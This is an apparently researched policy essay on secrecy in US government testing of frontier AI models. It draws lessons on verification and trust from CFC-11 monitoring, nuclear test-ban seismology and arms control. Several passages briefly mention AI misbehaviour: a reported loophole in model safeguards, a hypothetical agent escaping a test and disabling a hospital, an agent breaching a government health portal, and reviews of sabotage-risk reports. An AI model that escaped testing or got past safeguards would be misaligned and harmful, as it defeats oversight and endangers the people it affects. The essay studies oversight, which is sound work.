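Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel on the case, told Marcus that this kind of secrecy makes corruption, abuse and avoidable mistakes more likely. In its request, Protect Democracy cited reporting that President Trump had taken a close interest in companies' donations, and worried that financial ties could affect how agencies treated AI developers. It offered no evidence that a donation had bought anyone access to a model.

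There is good evidence that secrecy can protect mistakes. In a unanimous 1997 report, a bipartisan commission on government secrecy chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan described secrecy as a form of regulation. Unlike most regulations, which limit what citizens may do, the report said, secrecy limits what they may know, and they usually cannot see how officials apply it. The NSA's threshold limits both to some extent, because developers cannot read it but it affects how they release their products.

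In his foreword, Moynihan recalled a 1960 opinion survey in Cuba that found strong support for Fidel Castro. The results were public, but the officials who relied on secret reports to plan the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion took no notice of them. He argued that people with access to secrets may undervalue open information and have fewer critics to tell them so. AI testers could make the same mistake if they trusted a classified benchmark over published research that found flaws in similar tests.

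The commission did not compare secret programmes with similar open ones, so it could not measure how much more often secret programmes fail. Moynihan also chose examples that suited his argument. The commission wanted to reduce secrecy, not abolish it, because its members thought the government would protect its real secrets better if it kept fewer secrets overall. They recommended a statute to govern classification, but Congress has never passed it.

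The evidence about favouritism is thinner. In one well-documented case, Randy Cunningham pleaded guilty in 2005 to taking $2.4 million in bribes from defence contractors. He was a congressman on the House Intelligence Committee and was cleared to oversee secret programmes. Some of the contracts he steered to the contractors were classified, which made them hard for outsiders to question. Reporters caught him through public property records, which showed that a contractor had bought his house at an inflated price.

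Officials can also punish or favour companies in the open. In August 2026 a federal judge found that the Pentagon had penalised Anthropic to make an example of it for criticising the government, without any articulable reason to think the company would sabotage its model. The judge could reach that conclusion because officials had left a record of what they said and did. A company refused trusted-partner status under unpublished criteria has much less evidence to take to court.

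The government's explanation for withholding the partners' names is mildly reassuring, because if the names came from developers' customer lists, officials did not simply pick their friends. But officials could still have removed some customers, and outsiders can't check this without knowing the criteria and how many names they rejected. The government could publish both without identifying any customers.

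### What cleared overseers can see

The usual reply to these concerns is that people with the necessary access do review secret programmes. Inspectors general investigate waste and abuse inside agencies, congressional committees hold closed hearings, and judges can read secret documents in private. Each can see part of the AI testing system.

| Overseer | What it can see | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
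| Inspectors general of the NSA, Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security | Their own agencies' records, including classified ones | Decisions made in the White House, which has no inspector general |
| Intelligence committees | The NSA's classified work, as far as the agencies report it | Tests of commercial models, if officials do not regard these as intelligence activities |
| Other committees, such as those for commerce and homeland security | Agencies' unclassified records, and some classified ones by arrangement | The threshold and the results, if the NSA decides that members have no need to know |
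| Government Accountability Office | Most agencies' records, and models on public sale, which it can test itself | Much of what the intelligence agencies hold |
| Courts | The records at issue in a lawsuit, in private if the judge wishes | Whether the threshold is sensible, since judges decide only the legal question |

The White House has no inspector general, which matters because the National Cyber Director's office appears to hold much of the correspondence about trusted partners. Inspectors general elsewhere are also less secure in their jobs than they were. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. That September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

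Overseers with security clearances have sometimes done thorough work. Staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed about six million pages of CIA records on the detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. In December 2014 the committee published a summary of more than 500 pages, accusing the agency of misleading Congress and the White House about how well its methods worked. But the investigation took more than five years, and a frontier AI model may be obsolete within a year.

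The NSA's collection of phone records is a less encouraging example. The intelligence committees knew about it, and the judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, repeatedly approved it. These overseers had the necessary clearances, but the judges heard only the government's side. After the programme was leaked in 2013, civil liberties groups could challenge it in open court, and in 2015 an appeals court held that Congress had never authorised it.

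Legislators may soon press harder for access to the AI tests. CBS News reports that Democrats take power in Congress in January 2027, so they will be able to issue subpoenas as well as write letters. They may also test the president's November order telling federal contractors to consult the White House before answering Congress. A committee could demand the seven-page framework from the companies that reviewed it. Whether its members could discuss the framework in public would depend on whether it is properly classified.

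## Trust between governments

Congress can at least subpoena records of the American tests. Foreign governments can't, so they have to decide how far to trust what US officials tell them about AI risks. They may have doubts of three kinds:

- **Sincerity**: do the officials believe their own claim, or are they making it to gain an advantage?
- **Competence**: have they got the facts right?
- **Commitment**: will their government keep its promises, for example to respect a limit or report an accident?

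Trusting a government can mean trusting its sincerity, its competence or its promises, and a government can deserve one kind of trust without deserving the others. The US officials who gave nuclear inspectors the documents about uranium from Niger may well have believed them, but the documents were not authentic. Another government might be honest and correct about how well its models can hack, and still not tell other governments when one escapes its control. Publishing a test can ease doubts about sincerity and competence, but it is little evidence that the government will keep its promises.

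### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

*Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003), by David Cash, William Clark, Ronald Mitchell and colleagues, argues that to influence governments, a scientific assessment needs to be credible, relevant and legitimate to its intended users. An assessment is credible if they find its evidence and reasoning scientifically adequate. It is relevant (or "salient", in the paper's terms) if it answers a question they face in time for them to use the answer. It is legitimate if they think its authors worked fairly and took account of their interests and views.

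The US government's acid rain programme of the 1980s spent about $500 million over ten years on research that scientists generally found credible, but it had little relevance to policy because its main reports came too late to have much effect on the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990. The World Resources Institute, a research body in Washington, had a problem with legitimacy when it ranked countries by their contribution to global warming in 1990 and placed India, China and Brazil near the top. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, two Indian environmentalists, used the same emissions data but divided the planet's natural absorption of those emissions among countries by population, and reached a very different ranking. They objected that the institute had presented a choice about fairness as arithmetic.

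Cash and colleagues also found that efforts to improve one quality often weakened another. Adding authors from every affected country may make an assessment more legitimate but delay it. Secret intelligence may make an assessment more accurate, but foreign readers can't check the intelligence and have no reason to think that anyone considered their side. The framework is prone to hindsight bias, because a researcher who knows that governments acted on a report will tend to find that they thought it credible, relevant and fair.

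Credibility mainly affects doubts about competence, and legitimacy mainly affects doubts about sincerity. Neither does much to settle doubts about commitment, which the parties to the Montreal Protocol faced when someone started making CFC-11 again.

### The discovery of new CFC-11 emissions

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to make insulating foam. Developing countries had to stop producing it by 2010, and the parties had been reporting almost no production anywhere since 2006. If those reports were accurate, the amount in the air should have kept falling at least as fast as before. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012, in *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11*.

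Nobody can measure the whole world's emissions directly, but scientists can calculate them by rearranging the equation that Prather and colleagues used in 1991:

E = k (dC/dt + C/τ)

Here C/τ is the amount by which natural processes lower the concentration each year. If the concentration falls by less than that, CFC-11 must still be entering the air. *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* (2024), an essay on the treaty's unfinished work, gives Montzka and colleagues' estimate of emissions as 67 ± 3 kilotonnes a year for 2014 to 2016. That was 13 ± 5 kilotonnes a year, or 25 ± 13 per cent, more than before the rise.

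The estimated rise in CFC-11 emissions is more reliable than the estimated total. The air then held about 230 parts per trillion of CFC-11, so assuming an atmospheric lifetime of 52 years instead of 55 would add almost 6 kilotonnes to the annual estimate. It would add nearly the same amount to every year, so the estimates would still show a rise.

Some emissions were legal, because old foam leaks CFC-11. Montzka and colleagues thought demolishing old buildings could not plausibly explain so large an increase. Concentrations had also risen in the northern hemisphere relative to the southern, and air reaching Hawaii carried CFC-11 together with other industrial gases from eastern Asia. The researchers concluded that someone was probably producing CFC-11 without reporting it, but could not say who.

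### Tracing the emissions to eastern China

Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues located much of the source a year later, in *Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations* (2019). They used frequent measurements from Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and Hateruma, a small Japanese island, which showed short peaks of CFC-11 when the wind came from polluted regions. The researchers used weather data to calculate where the air had been, then estimated which pattern of emissions would best explain the peaks. Four versions of this method gave similar results.

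Emissions from eastern China were 7.0 ± 3.0 kilotonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase came mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces and accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The rest could have come from other parts of China or from another country, because the stations able to detect regional emissions covered only a small part of the world. Rigby and colleagues found no significant increase in the other regions covered, which did not include most of Africa, South America or central Asia.

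Meanwhile the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had asked Chinese foam companies what they were using. In July 2018 it reported that 18 companies in ten provinces had admitted to using CFC-11. The report identified what the gas was used for, which scientists could not learn from air samples. The Chinese government began nationwide inspections, and in 2020 a court fined a foam company and jailed its manager. But the inspectors found only small illegal producers, whose known output was far below the thousands of tonnes a year that the measurements implied.

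### The fall in emissions and its causes

Emissions then fell. In a second paper, published in 2021, Montzka and colleagues estimated that the world emitted 18 ± 6 kilotonnes less in 2019 than in 2018, a drop of about a quarter. Sunyoung Park and colleagues, using the Korean and Japanese stations, found that eastern China emitted 5.0 ± 1.0 kilotonnes in 2019, which was 10 ± 3 kilotonnes a year less than in 2014–2017 and no more than before the rise began.

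Exposure may have made China enforce the treaty, but part of the decline in illegal production may have begun before anyone published a paper. Park and colleagues also measured CFC-12, which factories often produce alongside CFC-11, and carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. Emissions of both fell one to two years earlier than those of CFC-11, which suggests that illegal production was already declining in 2017 or 2018, perhaps because China was cracking down on polluting factories for other reasons.

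The air measurements also give little information about the CFC-11 still in the new foam. According to *More to offer from the Montreal protocol*, the unexpected emissions between 2012 and 2019 totalled between 120 and 440 kilotonnes, while the amount stored in foam grew by between 146 and 1,320 kilotonnes. The foam will release much of that stored CFC-11 over the coming decades.

Even so, the measurements could detect emissions that self-reporting would miss. Officials will report zero for an illegal industry if they are lying or don't know about it. The instruments in Korea and Japan recorded the gas in either case, without anyone entering a Chinese factory. The data came from several countries, and other scientists could run their own models on them, so the Chinese and American governments did not have to trust each other.

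The measurements also helped China, because scientists in South Korea, Japan, Britain and the United States could confirm that emissions from eastern China had fallen. Other parties would have had good reason to doubt the Chinese government's word alone that the problem was solved.

Detection alone does not make a government comply. Emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, reached 17.2 ± 0.8 kilotonnes in 2019, about eight times what scientists expected given the promises of producer countries and companies to capture and destroy it. The Kigali Amendment has required destruction "to the extent practicable" since 2020, and as of November 2026 the parties were still discussing the discrepancy. Scientists can measure the gas well, but it is harder for governments to agree on which factories are responsible and what counts as practicable.

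### Publishing tests of Chinese models

An open-weight model is the closest AI equivalent to an air sample, because a foreign government can download and test it without the developer's permission. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American ones are not, so outsiders would find it easier to test Chinese models even if every government published everything it knew. CAISI could correct this imbalance because American developers give it access to their models, but its published assessments have made the imbalance worse.

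| Date | Model | Developer's country | Joint with UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | United States | Yes |
| December 2024 | o1 | United States | Yes |
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | China | No |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | China | No |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | No |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China | No |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | China | Yes |

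American models had disappeared from the titles well before the reported halt in June 2026. The change followed the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which included an instruction to study propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the best test of whether such reports can persuade anyone outside the United States. UK AISI and CAISI published it a week after Moonshot released the model and a few days before the model was due to become available for download. K3 never ran its own code on the target in ExploitBench, whereas the leading American models did so in about half the cases. It completed the whole simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven in ten for the two best models tested.

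The testers called their results preliminary and explained that the way Moonshot hosted K3 had allowed only a few of their usual tests. They said they had based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single benchmark, so the margin of error was wider than for other models. They also noted that the simulated network had no defenders and that they had deliberately built a way in.

They also reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and noted that the public versions of the American models have their safeguards on, unlike the versions they tested. The report does not name the American models in its main results, so a Chinese laboratory could repeat the K3 tests once that model was available, but could not check the American models' results.

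### How Beijing could read the reports

A sceptical official in Beijing could conclude from the K3 assessment that CAISI tests Chinese products in public to discourage people from buying them. Senator Budd's letter would support this, since he valued the reports for that reason. The official could also conclude that, by the US government's own measurements, the most dangerous hacking tools are American. Officials in Washington could reply that safeguards make those tools safer than K3, which anyone can download and alter. Neither side could settle the disagreement with the published scores, because it depends on how well the American safeguards work against a determined attacker.

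Chinese officials have said more about accusations of copying than about test results. On the day of the K3 assessment, a foreign ministry spokesman responded to a White House claim that Moonshot had trained K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable, a practice called distillation. The spokesman said China opposed "politicizing and instrumentalizing" trade and technology issues (Gokce, 2026, *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'*). In September the FBI, the NSA and CISA made similar accusations against four Chinese developers. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and accused Washington of "anxiety and double standards" (AP, 2026, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*).

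These replies are only indirect evidence of how Beijing sees the tests. But two of the three agencies in charge of the classified benchmark signed the September accusation. The head of the third, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, had raised the possibility of sanctions in July, according to *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. If those agencies announced that a Chinese model had proved dangerous in a secret test, Beijing would have an obvious reason to question their sincerity, even if the result was correct.

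Some Chinese commentators already reject American security assessments as a whole. Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026) carries a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report proposes that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release. The Chinese editors' introduction describes such security threats as arguments for getting the US government to suppress China. The editors still translated the report so that readers could judge it, which they could not have done if it were classified.

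### How US allies could read them

Britain co-wrote the K3 assessment, so its officials presumably trusted the work. AISI has also published its own comparisons of Chinese open-weight models with the leading closed models. An ally without such an institute can use these reports too. But it lacks an equivalent American account of American models, which its hospitals and ministries are more likely to have bought. To assess those models, it has to rely on Britain, the developers or its own experience. Australia, for example, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

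American politicians want allies to act on their assessments. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models that recommended working with allies. The report argues that these models are becoming riskier and that ordinary evaluations may miss some of the differences in how they behave. Part of the supporting material is in a classified annex, which the US government could show to close allies. But their ministers would still have to justify any restrictions to parliaments and companies that had not read it.

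In their foreword the committee chairmen compare Chinese AI models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecoms companies. Britain's experience with Huawei suggests how allies treat secret warnings when they have evidence of their own. British security officials oversaw a centre that examined Huawei's products. From 2015 its oversight board published annual reports, which criticised Huawei's engineering but did not attribute the flaws to Chinese state interference. In January 2020 American officials brought British ministers a dossier about the risks. Two weeks later Britain decided to let Huawei supply up to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks. It reversed the decision in July, after US sanctions had cut Huawei off from the chips that British officials had been able to assess. The sanctions seem to have changed British policy more than the dossier.

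### The directive against foreign users

The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 made allies doubt US commitment more than US test results. It barred all foreign nationals from the models, whether they worked for a British hospital or Chinese intelligence. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department issued the directive under its power over exports, apparently after another company reported a loophole in the models' restrictions. The department acted before the classified testing set up by the order of 2 June could have started.

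The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. If foreign attackers could get past the safeguards, each day of access might have given them more flaws to exploit, and publishing the method would have helped them. But officials could have described the kind of harm they feared and how long they expected the ban to last. Without that information, an allied government could not tell whether the administration had found a serious danger, had overreacted to a rival company's complaint, or was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. The administration's supporters denied that it was punishing Anthropic.

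The security specialists' open letter warned that the ban could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, according to the Associated Press. Foreign defenders had lost a tool for repairing their systems, while hostile governments could use other models. According to Anthropic's account in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*, the government lifted the controls after CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. Publishing the test results could have assured foreign customers that the problem was real and that Anthropic had dealt with it. An ally planning to defend its power grid with an American model now has to prepare for suddenly losing access to the model.

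### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

China and the United States have less reason to trust each other, but they have started to talk. President Xi and President Biden approved talks on AI in 2023, and a large American delegation went to Geneva for them in 2024. The Chinese side treated worries about uncontrollable AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a technology as a trap. Still, the two governments agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

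Mythos Preview alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing in spring 2026 and revived the idea of an emergency channel. Trump and Xi agreed to one in September, along with a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. The channel is meant to help calm serious incidents, but InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House did not say when it would open, which incidents would count or what each side would disclose.

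VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several specialists' views on what the channel would require. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects that one reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they pass it on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests a threshold of physical or economic harm on the scale of an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, but only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

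If an American company's agent escaped from a test and disabled a hospital in Chengdu, Chinese engineers trying to stop it would need to know which servers it was using and how to recognise its traffic. They would not need the model itself or the NSA's scores. Chinese leaders would want to know whether the incident was an accident, which would be harder to establish. A record of similar incidents that both sides had reported honestly would help, as would public investigations like those of the Hugging Face breach. If the only evidence of how the agent behaves came from a classified test, American officials might have to declassify it within hours or ask Beijing to take their word for it.

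In November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments could discuss how to stop an agent escaping from a test environment without revealing what any particular model could do. After the Shenzhen summit later that month, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in major military decisions. In the same interview, he called American technological leadership the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese summary of the summit promised more cooperation on AI, but early reports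 mentioned no exchange of testing methods.

An earlier hotline between China and the United States gives reason for caution. China suspended it in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A government that cuts off contact to show anger is most likely to do so in a crisis, when an accident is also most likely to be mistaken for an attack.

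### When inspection threatens security

If the two governments ever agreed to limit AI models, each would want to check on the other. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why this is difficult in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). A state will accept an arms agreement only if it can see enough of its rival's activity to detect cheating. But what an inspector sees may also help the inspector's government to attack, by revealing where weapons are or how to defeat them. An agreement is possible only if

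minimum transparency needed to detect cheating ≤ maximum transparency that each state can safely allow

In a simplified version of their model, the two states will keep arming if the minimum is higher than the maximum, even though both would be better off with a limit.

One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. UN inspectors had to search widely to find hidden weapons, and Iraq's leaders feared that the searches would expose them to attack. They had some reason to fear this, since American intelligence used the inspection mission to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed organisations that protected Saddam Hussein. By contrast, the superpowers could agree in 1972 to limit missile launchers because satellites could count them. The Iraqi case also shows why the theory is hard to test, since a government hiding weapons will give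 the same security reasons for refusing inspectors as one that is not.

The CFC-11 measurements required countries to reveal very little, because an air sample can show that a factory is emitting a gas but shows almost nothing else about the country. Checking a limit on AI models would require far more. To check that a laboratory had not trained an unusually capable hacking model, inspectors might want to test unreleased models and read training records. From this they could learn how to build a similar model, or which flaws it had found in other people's software. The same model can serve a bank or an army, so inspectors could not easily confine themselves to military projects. Counting specialised chips in large data centres would be less intrusive, but would show only how much computing power was available, not what a model could do.

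So far the record fits the theory. The agreements on nuclear command and military decisions include no known inspections, and neither country can readily check whether the other is complying. But the record also fits a simpler explanation, that neither government wants to slow its own developers. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, so he might have refused a limit even with perfect inspections.

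The theory also gives little support to some of the secrecy in US testing. Coe and Vaynman write about information that a rival could use in a war. The NSA's attack methods may be useful in that way, but the length of a review and the criteria for choosing trusted partners seem unlikely to be.

### Confidential sharing with an international body

Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson found that secrecy can sometimes help governments cooperate. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), they describe a government that has intelligence about another state's violation but won't reveal it because doing so would expose its spies or satellites. An international organisation that can protect secrets may solve this problem by letting the government show its evidence to the organisation's experts, who check it and act on it without sharing it more widely.

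Carnegie and Carson's main evidence comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency. For most of the Cold War, the agency had little ability to use or protect intelligence that its members shared. It strengthened both abilities after inspectors discovered in 1991 how much of Iraq's nuclear programme they had missed. Carnegie and Carson found that governments then shared more intelligence and that there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. Other changes in those years, including the end of the Cold War and stronger rights for inspectors, may explain part of the fall in suspected facilities.

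North Korea shows both the value and the limits of the method. In February 1993 the United States showed the agency's board satellite photographs of two sites where it suspected that North Korea was hiding nuclear waste. The photographs persuaded the board, which included countries with little trust in American intelligence, to demand an inspection. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

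Governments already cooperate on secret AI testing on a small scale. CAISI and UK AISI used some private benchmarks in their assessment of K3, and the two governments could compare results without releasing the questions. Sharing with rivals is harder, because no AI organisation has both the technical staff to check a secret test and the trust of the US and Chinese governments. The UN Panel relies on public evidence. The international network of AI institutes, which first met in San Francisco in 2024, did not include China among its founding members and has worked mainly on measurement methods. The US–China channel is direct, so no third party can confirm one government's claims to the other.

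Carnegie and Carson also acknowledge that a government can gain influence by choosing what to share. American officials could send an organisation every alarming result about Chinese models and none about their own, much as CAISI's published reports have done. Even if the organisation's experts confirmed each result, member governments would still get a distorted picture of the risk. Nuclear inspectors can partly correct for this by visiting declared sites. An AI body would need its own access to models from both countries, and American developers would have to agree to provide it or be required to.

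## Public assessments that use secret evidence

Scientists have sometimes published assessments of subjects whose most sensitive facts stayed secret, including radioactive fallout, underground explosions and Arctic ice. They found evidence they could release without revealing secrets about weapons or satellites. AI companies and government institutes are now trying similar arrangements, with mixed results.

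### Measuring fallout without bomb designs

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The next month India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a halt to testing. In December 1955 the UN General Assembly instead set up a scientific committee, UNSCEAR, to assess the levels and effects of radiation. It had members from 15 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Some historians think the governments that were testing bombs supported the committee partly to delay a ban.

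To estimate how much radiation people received, the committee needed to know how much strontium-90 and caesium-137 had reached soil, milk and human bone, but not how the bombs were designed. Governments sent in measurements, and the committee published its estimates in 1958 and 1962. *United Nations Scientific Body still Tracks Radiation 50 Years on* (UN Information Service, 2006) describes them as a summary of the knowledge of the time. Fallout came down almost everywhere, so a laboratory in Sweden or India could check the figures against measurements of its own rain and soil.

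Public research on fallout revealed some information about the secret weapons. Japanese scientists found an unusual form of uranium in the 1954 ash, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat used their published results to work out the bomb's basic design. Secrecy also made it harder for the committee to forecast how much fallout had yet to come down from the stratosphere. Knowing the size of every explosion would have helped, but the American and Russian governments did not publish full lists of their tests until the 1990s.

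The members approved the 1958 report unanimously, although Soviet delegates had wanted it to call for an immediate end to testing. The majority thought this went beyond the committee's task. In 1963 the three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. An official quoted by the International Atomic Energy Agency said UNSCEAR's early reports had provided the scientific foundation for the ban. The reports probably did settle how far fallout spread, but public protest and the Cuban missile crisis also pushed governments towards a treaty.

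### Seismic monitoring for a test ban

The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, largely because governments could not agree on how to detect them. Scientists from East and West had met in Geneva in 1958 and designed a network of about 170 monitoring stations. Within months, American officials announced that data from their newest tests showed small explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the scientists had assumed. Soviet officials suspected this was an excuse. Richards and Zavales conclude in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that all the most important technical issues had come up by 1963, so the long delay that followed did not happen because scientists didn't know what to study.

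In July 1976 Sweden, which had no nuclear weapons, formally proposed an expert group on monitoring (Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, 1976). The Group of Scientific Experts, mostly seismologists sent by governments, worked for the next 20 years and planned a system in which stations would routinely report the time and strength of the signals they detected (Level I data) and send complete recordings on request (Level II). International data centres would combine the reports to locate each event. One of the group's reports to the Conference on Disarmament included a draft operations manual for the centres.

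The group then ran three large technical tests of the system. Thirty-seven countries contributed data to the first, in 1984. The second was in 1991, and Ringdal (1996) reports that the third began full-scale operation on 1 January 1995.

Governments kept their bomb designs, spy satellites and much of their own monitoring data secret throughout. They could compare the shared recordings with their secret ones and complain if the two did not match. The group also proposed that the data centres locate events but leave each government to decide whether an event was an earthquake or a bomb. Scientists from rival countries could therefore agree on the evidence without accusing anyone.

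Negotiations on a complete ban began in 1994 under instructions, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, to take the group's work into account. Ringdal credits the group with making seismic monitoring the most advanced of the four technologies planned for the treaty. By February 1997, 142 countries had signed, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). The network has since detected all six of North Korea's announced tests.

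But the group could not make governments want a treaty. In October 1999 the physics organisation AIP reported that seismologists were publicly explaining how stations would detect violations while Senate leaders were backing away from a vote. The Senate voted later that month and rejected the treaty, which has still not entered into force. Some senators doubted that monitoring could catch very small tests, but many also worried that American warheads might not stay reliable without testing.

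### Blurred pictures from spy satellites

In the early 1990s the US government gave several dozen environmental scientists, known as MEDEA, security clearances to study spy-satellite photographs. New Security Beat lists two major sets of images that the government declassified with the group's help: Cold War reconnaissance photographs, and pictures of environmentally sensitive sites around the world taken over a long period.

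In 1999 MEDEA's scientists asked intelligence agencies to photograph sea ice at four places in the Arctic every summer, and they added two more in 2005. According to the National Academies, the agencies kept the originals "in trust" in classified archives, aiming to release them eventually. The agencies later made lower-resolution copies that they considered safe to publish. The copies showed cracks and pools of meltwater in the ice but did not reveal how sharp the satellites' original pictures were.

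Audubon's *Declassified Arctic Sea Ice Images Released* reports that other scientists still tried and failed to get the copies, although the government had already declassified many of the images. On 15 July 2009 the National Academies recommended publication. Within hours, the Interior Department released about 700 Arctic images and 500 of sites in the United States, with details visible down to about a yard, according to Insurance Journal (2009). Officials could hardly have completed a new security review that quickly, so the main obstacle by then was probably that nobody had been told to publish the images.

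The US Navy did something similar with its submarines' sonar records of ice thickness, rounding the dates and positions before releasing them. In 1999 Drew Rothrock and colleagues compared such records with measurements from the 1990s and found that the ice had thinned by about 40 per cent since the 1960s and 1970s. Rounding positions by a few kilometres made little difference to an average over the whole Arctic.

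Anyone could examine the blurred images, but only people with clearances could compare them with the originals or find out which images the agencies had withheld. This was a fairly minor concern for ice, because civilian satellites provided coarser images of the same places and the agencies had little reason to mislead anyone about the ice. The arrangement also depended on official goodwill, and the CIA closed MEDEA in 2015.

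### Summaries and cleared reviewers for AI tests

No agency seems to have published an unclassified summary of a test under the June 2026 order. An agency could borrow from MEDEA by rounding a success rate, describing a target without identifying it, or waiting a few months to publish. But readers couldn't inspect the evidence behind a rounded score the way they can inspect the ice in a blurred photograph. A summary can also leave out much of the doubt in the secret evidence, as the US white paper on Iraqi weapons did.

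Reviewers with access to both versions could catch such omissions. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that federally funded research centres check classified AI evaluations, which would provide some of these reviewers. For now, the best examples of such review come from companies. In March, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had given METR the unredacted text, and the review covers both the report's argument and the redactions in the public version.

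A reviewer of this kind can disagree openly. In May METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey of how people used the models gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. The public would have found it harder to reach that judgement because the report relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

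Anthropic also published a Claude model's review of one of its risk reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the review objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident the review rated among the most informative about the model's alignment, and argued that the company could have published a less detailed account instead. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

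### Joint tests by government institutes

When UK AISI and CAISI test a model together, each can correct the other's mistakes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both institutes, which let them do this for unreleased American models too. A result they agreed on would still persuade the Chinese government less than the seismologists' findings did, because the institutes work for governments that are close allies.

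Rival governments could copy the Group of Scientific Experts and test the method before they need to rely on it. American, British and Chinese institutes could each run the same harmless exercise on the same open-weight model and compare scores. If the scores differed, they could look for the cause in how they had set up the model, how long they let it run or what they counted as success. None of them would have to reveal a secret test. They could not wait 20 years for a treaty, as the seismologists did, because the exercise would be out of date by then.

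Evaluators may also be able to hide their tests from a developer while using its model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot between Google DeepMind and AVERI, an auditing institute, in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. Google's researchers expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for government evaluators. An agency could test a model with sensitive questions without showing them to its developer, but this would not give outsiders any more information.

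### Evaluators inside companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Ten days later OpenAI published its principles for assessors. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that these principles included time to fix problems before publication.

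The first negotiations were mostly about who would control the text. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports.

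Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a laboratory while having other significant business with it.

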